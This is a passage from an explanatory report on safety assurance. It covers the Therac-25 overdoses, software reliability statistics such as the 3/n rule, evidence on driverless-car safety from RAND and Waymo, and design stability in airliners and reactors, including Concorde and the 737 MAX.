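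Nobody has established what caused the other three overdoses. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the one at Yakima in 1987. If so, AECL had repaired a switch that was working.

### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then the problem stopped for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that beginners made unusual edits, some of which triggered the same error. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the only damage was blown fuses.

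The hardware that protected the Therac-20's patients had also hidden the fault. Years of use without injuries were evidence that the software was safe with that hardware in place. When AECL reused the software without the hardware, that evidence no longer applied. In her retrospective *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson complains that people still assume reused software is safer because it has had more use.

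### Why nobody connected the reports

American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers to report deaths and serious injuries, but hospitals did not have to until the law changed in 1990. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. Clinics with a Therac-25 heard about one another's problems mostly through personal contacts.

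AECL was thus best placed to see a pattern, but it had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents. After the Hamilton accident, it told American users to check the turntable by eye but didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital there had apparently been no similar injuries. Hager recalled hearing the same at Tyler a month later, when AECL already knew about the Hamilton accident, Yakima's complaint and probably the Georgia lawsuit. At a users' meeting that summer, AECL's representative said the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy of keeping things quiet.

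The faults also left little trace. The Marietta clinic had switched off the printout that would have recorded the treatment. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton failure and told the FDA that they could only suspect its cause. Yet the company told hospitals that its new switch arrangement had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. AECL could not have calculated that figure without knowing what had gone wrong.

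This claim affected how the staff at Yakima interpreted their patient's burn three months later. Their physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, they did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. They instead X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin, and found that they did not.

By November 1985, the Canadian regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had proposed some of the right remedies. Both asked for a turntable sensor independent of the computer, and the regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to stop treatment completely. AECL did not then install the sensor, which would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose. It still let operators override pauses in treatment, but reduced the limit from five times to three.

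### Hardware again

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and it declared the machine defective in May 1986. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating a full set of corrections when the sixth patient was injured. In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators asked AECL to tell clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

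The corrections included the independent turntable sensor and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that year that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results. This was a much better argument than the 1983 analysis because it did not depend on a complete list of programming errors. The hardware still needed checking, however. The FDA found that AECL's description of the turntable circuit had the "high" and "low" signals reversed.

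### Rules for medical software

The FDA let the Therac-25 onto the market through a procedure in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After the accidents, the agency extended its guidelines to software. Its current software guidance, from June 2023, replaced a 2005 version and recommends more documentation for riskier devices.

The main international standard, IEC 62304, first appeared in 2006 and took its current form in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical device software* (2015). It requires manufacturers to plan the software, write down its requirements, design and test it, control changes and investigate reported problems. The standard treats maintenance as being as important as development, because many incidents follow servicing or unsuitable updates. Manufacturers can choose their own documents and development method.

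When manufacturers decide how strictly to treat a program, they must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. They start from the harm a failure could do and may not discount it by citing a low probability of failure, such as AECL's 10^−11. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, finds this rule troublesome because manufacturers often overlook that it applies only to this classification. The institute reported in July 2026 that the committee revising the standard had received almost 1,500 comments on a draft, and that the second edition might not appear until 2029. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), the working draft puts its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

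The FDA went further with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. After years of software errors, failed alarms and wrong doses, the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommended that makers submit a safety assurance case, another name for a safety case. In it, a maker has to argue that it has dealt with the causes of each hazard and that its list of hazards is complete. The examples in the guidance include a key press that registers twice and warnings so frequent that users ignore them, as operators of the Therac-25 did. The recommendation isn't binding, but the FDA compares the arguments it receives with reports about pumps already in use.

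### Do the rules reduce failures?

Direct evidence is scarce. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes a trial of assurance cases in 30 applications between 2010 and 2012. The agency cleared more pumps, makers withdrew fewer applications, and FDA review took about as long as before, although makers needed more time to answer questions. The agency also reported better results from factory inspections. These are encouraging signs that the paperwork improved, but they do not show whether fewer patients were harmed.

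Leveson writes that radiation overdoses have continued, and that the FDA puts more effort into collecting reports about accelerators than into preventing accidents. In her experience, almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program did what its designers specified but the specification was wrong. Most standards concentrate on whether programmers implemented the specification correctly. If she is right, the Therac-25 is an unusual case, and rules aimed at coding errors like those in its software will miss the more common problem. The standard does require manufacturers to analyse requirements, but the Johner Institute reports that even some large companies write two versions of them, one for auditors and one for developers.

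Leveson prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which admits only verifiable evidence and excludes probabilities of future events. By 2017 the programme had gone 54 years without losing a submarine. The Navy had previously lost one about every three years and would have lost about 18 more at that rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But submarines changed in other ways over those decades, and their record is not evidence about medical software.

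She also writes that in every software accident she has studied, decision makers had believed, because of a probabilistic risk assessment, that the accident could not happen. This is a serious warning about these estimates, especially since testing cannot confirm very low failure rates for software. But an accident investigator sees only the systems that failed. To know whether risk assessments usually mislead, she would also have to count the assessed systems that had no accident.

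### Mechanisms without rates

Investigators traced one Therac-25 overdose to a single byte of memory, but they could not work out how often the machine overdosed patients, because they would have needed to count all the overdoses and all the treatments. The first burn at Yakima was put down to "cause unknown", and the staff recognized it as an overdose only after a second patient developed the same striped burn a year later. Other clinics may have had milder cases that nobody recognized.

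The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years. If each had about 33 sessions, as the first victim's prescription implied, the two overdoses were roughly one in 8,000 treatments. But both happened within three weeks, after two years without any, and the same operator, a fast typist, entered the treatment data each time. A clinic with a slower operator might have used the machine for many years without an accident.

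## Evidence from use: how much accumulated operation can prove

The clinic in Tyler had given roughly 16,500 treatments with its Therac-25 before the machine injured anyone there. Engineers call such a record of real use "operating experience." It is the most direct evidence of safety, but a record without failures rules out only failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have occurred by then.

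### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, because e^−3 ≈ 0.05. So if the machine has run for *n* hours without failing:

95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After n flights, miles or treatments without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Tyler's 16,500 treatments put the bound at one overdose in 5,500. The two overdoses that followed suggest a rate of about one in 8,000, so the bound was correct but far too high to protect the patients.

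Requirements for aircraft are much stricter, and critical systems on airliners should have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. A required failure rate this low, which testing before use cannot confirm, is called ultra-high reliability.

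A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even if one unit ran that long without failing, the evidence would be modest, because a unit that fails on average once in a billion hours has a 37 percent chance of doing the same. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that would take three times as long without a failure, about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, but such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

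### An even chance

The 95 percent in the rule is not the probability that a particular machine meets the bound. To calculate that, someone has to say how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini did this for an observer with almost no prior knowledge, who considers all failure rates equally plausible. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, they found:

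chance of running for a further time *t* without failing = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. Before observers can give it a 50 percent chance of running a billion hours without a failure, they must first see it run a billion hours without one.

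Engineers usually know more than this observer, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked how confident the engineers would need to be before testing. In one example, the engineers want to be 50 percent confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. They reach 50 percent after a successful test only if they were already 46 percent confident, so the test adds just four percentage points.

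### Diminishing returns from debugging

Testing also lets programmers find and remove faults, but this may not make a program ultra-reliable, even if they keep going. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures that occurred while a command and control system was being tested. The table shows some of their results, in seconds of running time.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated average time to next failure | Testing time ÷ time to next failure |
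|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure less than quadrupled, to only about 18 minutes.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one prevents fewer failures. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year.

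A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore suggests treating a repaired safety-critical program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. For 99 percent confidence that a reactor's shutdown software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers would need about 46,000 successful demands in a row. They could feasibly run that many in simulation, but they would have to restart the count after every repair.

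### Redundant versions

Engineers protect against worn-out parts by installing spares. They can try something similar with software by having three teams write the same program separately and using the output that the majority of versions produce. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether this overcomes the limits of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

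Suppose each of the three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. The vote fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If they fail independently, each of the three pairs fails together once in a trillion runs, so the chance of a failed vote is about one in 93 million per hour. But if the versions fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in 100 per hour.

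Engineers would therefore have to show that the versions fail independently, which can take as much testing as the original problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

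John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. Using several versions together is still more reliable than using one, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

Littlewood thinks it is more promising to pair a complex computer system with a backup so simple that engineers might prove its design free of faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup's design has a fault, both fail together at most once in a million demands. This calculation also assumes independence, but only between the main system's failures and whether the backup has a fault. That is easier to believe than that two complex programs have no tendency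 to fail on the same inputs.

### No fixed ceiling

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their argument still valid about 20 years after writing it. Faster computers now allowed much longer simulated tests, so engineers had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers were right.

Other writers had credited the pair with setting a hard limit on the reliability engineers can show, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The pair replied that they had never set one and that applying the same limit to every system "would be absurd". A nuclear shutdown system might need only a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control depends on enormous networks of programs. What engineers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing they can do.

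Some engineers conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Others use the same difficulty to defend the guidelines for airliner software, which prescribe good practice without asking for a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object to both positions, because deciding which practices work better requires some estimate of how often accidents would follow. Littlewood acknowledges that the good safety record of recent airliners gives the defenders of the guidelines some support, but he adds that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

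### Three assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system and its conditions of use stayed the same and that somebody noticed every failure. Each of these assumptions is often false.

Suppose engineers changed a machine nine-tenths of the way through its operating record. Unless they can argue that the earlier hours are still relevant, only the last tenth counts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*.

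A safety record from one set of conditions may not hold under another. The Therac-20's clean record depended on its hardware interlocks. Even an unchanged program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, nobody knew how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one.

The bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, *n* uses with no known failures support a bound of 6/*n*. American regulators once learned of less than 1 percent of the serious problems with medical devices in hospitals. At 1 percent, the bound would be 300/*n*, so a device with no reported failures in 30,000 uses might still fail as often as once in 100 uses.

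### RAND's mileage estimates

Driverless cars are the best-known application of these statistics. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

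It takes much longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a 20 percent lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars to be safe before companies offered them to the public. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programmes and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

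### Counting what engineers already know

RAND's calculation was based only on a car's mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who had reworked the problem with colleagues, considered this unrealistic because nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions. These precautions can legitimately reduce the mileage needed to show that the car is safe, but only if the developers can justify how much confidence they place in them.

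Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors include such confidence without exaggerating it. They state only what they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90 percent sure, before any driving, that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. For the case where they are right, they assume the rate is exactly a tenth, the highest their claim allows. For the case where they are wrong, they assume it is just above the human rate, because a car slightly worse than human drivers is more likely to have a clean record than one that is much worse.

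If *c* is the assessors' initial confidence, *L* is the human death rate and the cars have driven *n* miles without a death, the probability that their rate is no higher than *L* is at least:

*c* × e^(−0.1*Ln*) ÷ [*c* × e^(−0.1*Ln*) + (1 − *c*) × e^(−*Ln*)]

With *L* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance needed to reach 95 percent depends heavily on *c*:

| Initial confidence | Miles needed without a death |
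|---|---|
| 90 percent | 76 million |
| 50 percent | 300 million |
| 10 percent | 524 million |

Good earlier evidence cuts RAND's 275 million miles by almost three-quarters, but weak evidence makes the requirement longer. (The comparison is loose, because RAND's 95 percent is not a probability that the cars are safe enough.)

Starting at 90 percent is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all *k* of its previous uses and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 2). Eight successes would give 90 percent, but only if all eight products were similar to the new one and had proved safe enough in service. Few developers have such a history for a new technology.

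### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, cars from Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they were in about 182 crashes with injuries, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures were about 3 instead of 58, a reduction of 95 percent.

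Comparisons like this require some judgment. Waymo increased the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo also includes crashes regardless of who caused them, so those caused by other drivers count against its cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study, and its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study is strong evidence that the cars crashed less often than people on the roads where they were used, but the institute warned that the current data collection system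 was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that RAND used. But Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks Waymo's incidents for lawyers and others, lists a fatal collision in January 2025. If that was the only death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and the bound rises to about 1.75 per 100 million miles.

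At RAND's death rate for human drivers, this distance would produce about three deaths on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 21 percent. If the cars' death rate were 82 percent lower, as their injury rate is, that chance would be about 90 percent. A single death fits the lower rate better but does not rule out the human rate. RAND's rate is a national average that includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is not an ideal comparison for taxis on city streets.

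The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many kinds of crash cause both. It is a better guide to deaths than Deepwater Horizon's low number of workplace injuries was to the risk of a blowout. But the drop would not reveal a rare software failure that kills people in a way human drivers seldom do.

### What the average conceals

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. The reduction is 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 48 percent for rear-end collisions.

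An average over all past miles also responds slowly to recent changes. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82 percent reduction at about 220 million miles. If the injury rate had then doubled for the next 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only to about 79 percent. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles may have been driven by cars that differ from those now on the road.

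Crash figures omit dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after repeated school bus violations in Austin. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. California still called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" on 11 November and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

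The large total mileage is weak evidence of safety in such situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and a Waymo is ten times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere. In 271 million miles, the expected number of such crashes is about 0.2, compared with about 182 injury crashes in total, so nobody could detect the problem from the injury figures. Waymo's comparison also uses human crash rates that exclude freeways, so its 82 percent figure does not measure how safely its cars drive on them.

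Similar incidents had led Waymo to pause its freeway service in May and make corrections. It began restoring the service in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. By Littlewood's cautious rule, Waymo's freeway record restarted from zero after the May corrections and will restart after the next ones.

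## Design stability and the relevance of past experience

A new airliner has no service record of its own when it first carries passengers. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, its tests would be the only evidence that it is safe. Regulators approve it anyway, judging that each of its critical systems will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and they have mostly been right. The sociologist John Downer attributes their success to design stability, which means changing a design so little between versions that the old version's record remains evidence about the new one.

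### Downer's argument

Downer reasons in four steps:

1. Tests and calculations cannot establish ultra-high reliability. No test lasts a billion hours. Engineers who test parts separately and multiply the failure rates must assume that the tests resemble real use and that the parts fail independently.
2. Airliners reach this reliability all the same, and regulators predict it correctly.
3. The regulators' knowledge must therefore come from somewhere other than tests and calculations.
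4. It comes from the service record of earlier airliners, which the new ones closely resemble.

Accident figures support the claim that airliners are this reliable. Regulators conventionally assume that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures. If each happens at most once in a billion flight hours, together they should cause at most one accident in 10 million hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) lists 211 hull losses, meaning jets destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair, from 1991 to 2000. Investigators had established the main cause of 146, which was the flight crew in 96 cases and the aircraft itself in 19. Jets made about 160 million flights in that decade, at a little under two hours each, so the aircraft was the main cause about once in 16 million hours, or once in 11 million if the unexplained losses had the same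 mix of causes. Both rates are roughly in line with the forecast of one in 10 million.

Downer concludes that regulators judge a new airliner much as an army judges a rifle, by how often it has failed so far. Such a record is reliable only while conditions stay the same. American data on infantry rifles, for example, became much less useful in Vietnam, partly because of the humidity.

Aircraft became safer because the industry investigated its failures and corrected its designs, not simply because it built up a long record. In a book review for the LSE, Downer notes that 51 fatal airline accidents happened in 1929, about one per million miles flown, and that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. Improving aircraft this way requires long service, because the faults that tests miss tend to appear only in rare circumstances. It also requires stable designs, because the lessons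 are often very specific. For example, what engineers learned from Aloha Airlines 243 about salt water and cracks between rivets is useful only if the next aircraft has similar joints. Regulators can predict how reliable a new version will be from the old version's record alone if the two are closely similar, but making the new version more reliable requires investigating past failures.

### Concorde

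Concorde, which carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, was very unlike other airliners. Its wing shape forced it to land at a steep angle, so it needed unusual landing gear and a nose that moved to let the pilots see the runway. Its engines sat in shared housings, which the rules forbid on other jetliners.

On 25 July 2000 a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal. A tyre burst, debris hit a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. The crash killed all 109 people on board and four on the ground. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000*, the aircraft dated from 1975 but had made only 4,873 flights, which is fewer than four a week.

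Downer estimates that the Concorde fleet made about 50,000 flights in total. AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives 80,000, and Boeing's rate of 12.05 hull losses per million departures implies 83,000, since Concorde had one hull loss. In 2000 the world's other jets made that many flights in two days. All jets had 1.75 hull losses per million departures from 1959 to 2000, so Concorde's rate was about seven times as high, or eleven times by Downer's count.

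One crash is a weak basis for estimating an accident rate. An aircraft as safe as the average jet would have had about a 14 percent chance of at least one hull loss in 83,000 flights. But most hull losses come from crew errors, and Downer's argument is about the machine. The aircraft itself was the main cause of about 0.17 hull losses per million flights of ordinary jets in the 1990s. At that rate, Concorde would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of such a loss. This comparison is less favorable to Concorde, but it assumes that the aircraft was the main cause of the crash, even though the metal strip had fallen from another aircraft.

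Concorde's earlier tyre failures are better evidence than its single crash. French investigators counted 57 burst tyres since 1976, and bursts had damaged a fuel tank at least six times before the Paris crash, according to Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"*. Before Concorde could fly again, the authorities required flexible linings in the fuel tanks, new tyres and stronger protection for wiring near the wheels, according to the French accident report hosted by the FAA (2022). Engineers could have learned from the earlier bursts that these changes were needed, but with only 14 aircraft in service, they had few cases of each kind of failure to learn from.

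### Reactors and the French fleet

Nuclear regulators have much less experience to draw on. Downer counts roughly 400 reactors operating before the Fukushima accident in 2011, spread across several basic types and successive generations. Builders also adapted individual plants to local risks such as floods and earthquakes.

After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from plants elsewhere. That may be true, but Downer points out that if an accident at one design is not evidence about another, neither are the first design's years without an accident.

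One remedy is to build many reactors alike. France did this after the oil crisis of the 1970s, and all but one of its 57 reactors are pressurized-water reactors from three main series. They have run for more than 2,000 reactor-years without a core melting. Even if all that experience counts for every plant, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about one meltdown in 700 reactor-years. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the fleet would have to run for more than 500 years without a meltdown.

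Standardization has helped French engineers find faults, because after finding a crack in one reactor, they know where to look in the others. In 1991 a test at the Bugey plant revealed a crack in a tube passing through the lid of a reactor vessel. The national electricity company, EDF, found similar cracks elsewhere and replaced lids across the fleet.

Similarity between plants can also put many of them out of action together. In late 2021 inspectors found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux, one of France's newer nuclear plants. EDF shut down reactors of the same design and then others, and France's nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in over thirty years. It can be harder for a regulator to order a shutdown when an electricity shortage is certain to follow and an accident is only possible.

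The cracks also support Downer's case for small changes. EDF attributed them largely to the layout of the pipes, which its engineers had altered in the newer series. The oldest reactors, which kept the inherited layout, were hardly affected. But most of the fleet went into service within about fifteen years, so the reactors are also aging at the same time, and their good record at 30 years is weak evidence against a fault that develops at 50.

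### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed by March 2019, two years after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the model by amending an existing certificate. The design had seemed stable because it was the fourth generation of an aircraft that American regulators first certified in 1967.

The MAX had larger, more efficient engines. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward, which made the aircraft tend to pitch up in some conditions, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS ran on the existing flight control computer, so it required no obvious new hardware.

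The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to review its approval of the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to act at low speed as well, which made it much more powerful. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without examining closely enough whether they still applied, and it did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed. It also assumed pilots would immediately correct the controls if something went wrong. Information about MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

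The first two safety problems the FAA (2021) listed for the MAX were that MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that it could keep repeating its command. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots what to do if the tail moved by itself, but the MAX kept flying. The problems revealed by the first crash had not been fixed in the design when another MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

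Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 0.27 hull losses per million departures for the MAX, 0.16 for the previous generation of 737, and 1.05 for all jets since 1959. The MAX figure makes the original MAX look much safer than it was, because both losses happened before the repairs and most of the flights came after them.

The crashes do not refute Downer's claim that a record remains useful while a design stays stable, because the fatal fault was in something new. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and suspects that Boeing's culture had changed. But his theory can be tested only if someone can say beforehand which changes are small. Otherwise, whenever a derivative crashes, one can conclude that the design had not been stable, and whenever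 a novelty succeeds, that it had not been new.

The MAX also shows a limit of treating safety as reliability. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) argues that two older theories of accidents confuse safety with reliability. On the accident flights, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had specified, so even a long search for parts that break would not have found the mistake in the specification.

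### Large changes that went well

Airliners have changed more than the word "stability" suggests. In aircraft with fly-by-wire controls, a computer receives the pilots' inputs and moves the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 introduced fly-by-wire to mainstream airliners in 1988. By the end of 2025, the original A320 family had 0.17 hull losses per million departures, practically the same rate as the conventionally controlled 737 generation before the MAX.

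Boeing's 787, whose fuselage and wings are made largely of carbon-fibre composites, has no hull losses in the same statistics. The count excludes the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because the category of the accident was still undetermined. In August 2026 the aviation site aero.de wrote in *Indien* (2026) that there was still no full report, although India had moved away from the theory that the fuel switches had malfunctioned.

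Downer replies that neither technology was really untried, since military aircraft had used both for decades. Air forces accept more risk than airlines and so, almost by accident, test technologies for them. He acknowledges research finding that many aviation engineers regarded composites as a radical innovation, but prefers his own definition.

His reply is only partly convincing. A fighter flies fewer hours than an airliner, under different loads and with different maintenance, so it took tests and calculations to work out which parts of the military record applied to a passenger jet. In his third step, Downer also assumes that if analysis cannot prove ultra-high reliability by itself, the regulators' knowledge must come from elsewhere. But analysis and experience could each supply part of it, and analysis has improved since the Comet.

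Newer designs have also had better safety records. From 1991 to 2000, the first generation of jets had 25.5 accidents per million departures, and the newest had 1.8. Some of that gap reflects which operators were still flying the oldest aircraft, and some of the improvement came from correcting known faults, as Downer would expect. But the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) also credits weather forecasting, navigation aids, air traffic control, crew training and maintenance, so changes to airframes do not explain all of the improvement.

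Design stability has drawbacks too. Downer mentions aircraft whose wings and body form a single shape, as in the B-2 bomber. Such aircraft might carry passengers further on less fuel, but airlines don't use them. Keeping an old design can also preserve its weaknesses. The 737's low stance made sense in the 1960s, but fifty years later it forced Boeing to mount the engines further forward and led it to add MCAS. The MAX also kept a cockpit without the central crew-alerting system of Boeing's newer airliners. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) discusses this in its coverage of exceptions to the certification rules.

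### Who decides that a change is small?

Under the Changed Product Rule in American law, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must meet the latest safety standards in the areas the change affects. It may use older standards if the change is not significant, or if meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little to safety. Parts that the change does not affect can stay under the old standards. The Boeing 737 MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of requirements, some dating from 1967.

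The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or their interaction with the pilots. The panel recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also called for criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate.

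Even a small doubt about whether a design change is safe can matter. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a modification is harmless, but that if they are wrong, the aircraft will crash as often as Concorde did, 12 times per million flights. The 1 percent chance that they are wrong adds an expected 0.12 crashes per million flights. Ordinary jets in the 1990s had about 0.17 crashes per million flights from all failures of the aircraft itself.

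A better test than the size of a modification is whether it creates a new way to lose the aircraft or relies on people to react in a way that nobody has checked. A redesigned seat would normally do neither, but MCAS did both, although it was only a software function in an existing computer. A change that does either may still be safe, but the manufacturer cannot show this from the old safety record and needs new evidence for that part of the design.

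Formally, the manufacturer proposes how to classify a change and the FAA decides. In practice, the FAA had delegated much of the approval work on the MAX to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly came under undue pressure. Delegation is normal around the world, and the panel did not consider it unsafe in itself. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Downer doubts that any rule could define a "light modification" perfectly, so the decision will always depend on judgment. The manufacturer's employees are best placed to make that judgment, but their employer saves time and money when a change is classified as small.

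## Comparing the industries: what made assurance catch up

Boeing had fifty years of 737 flights to draw on when it designed the 737 MAX, but most new technologies began with much less. The table lists what people relied on at first and how long they took to adopt a strong method of assurance, meaning one aimed directly at the main danger. The dates of first wide use are approximate, so the gaps between first wide use and adoption are too.

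| Technology and first wide use | Evidence at the time | First strong method, and when adopted | Accident that forced its adoption | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboat boilers, about 1810 | Boats that had not exploded | Yearly pressure tests by federal inspectors, 1852 | Many explosions, including the *Moselle* in 1838 | About 40 |
| American factory boilers, by 1850 | Builders' experience | State boiler rules, 1908 | Brockton shoe factory, 1905 | Nearly 60 |
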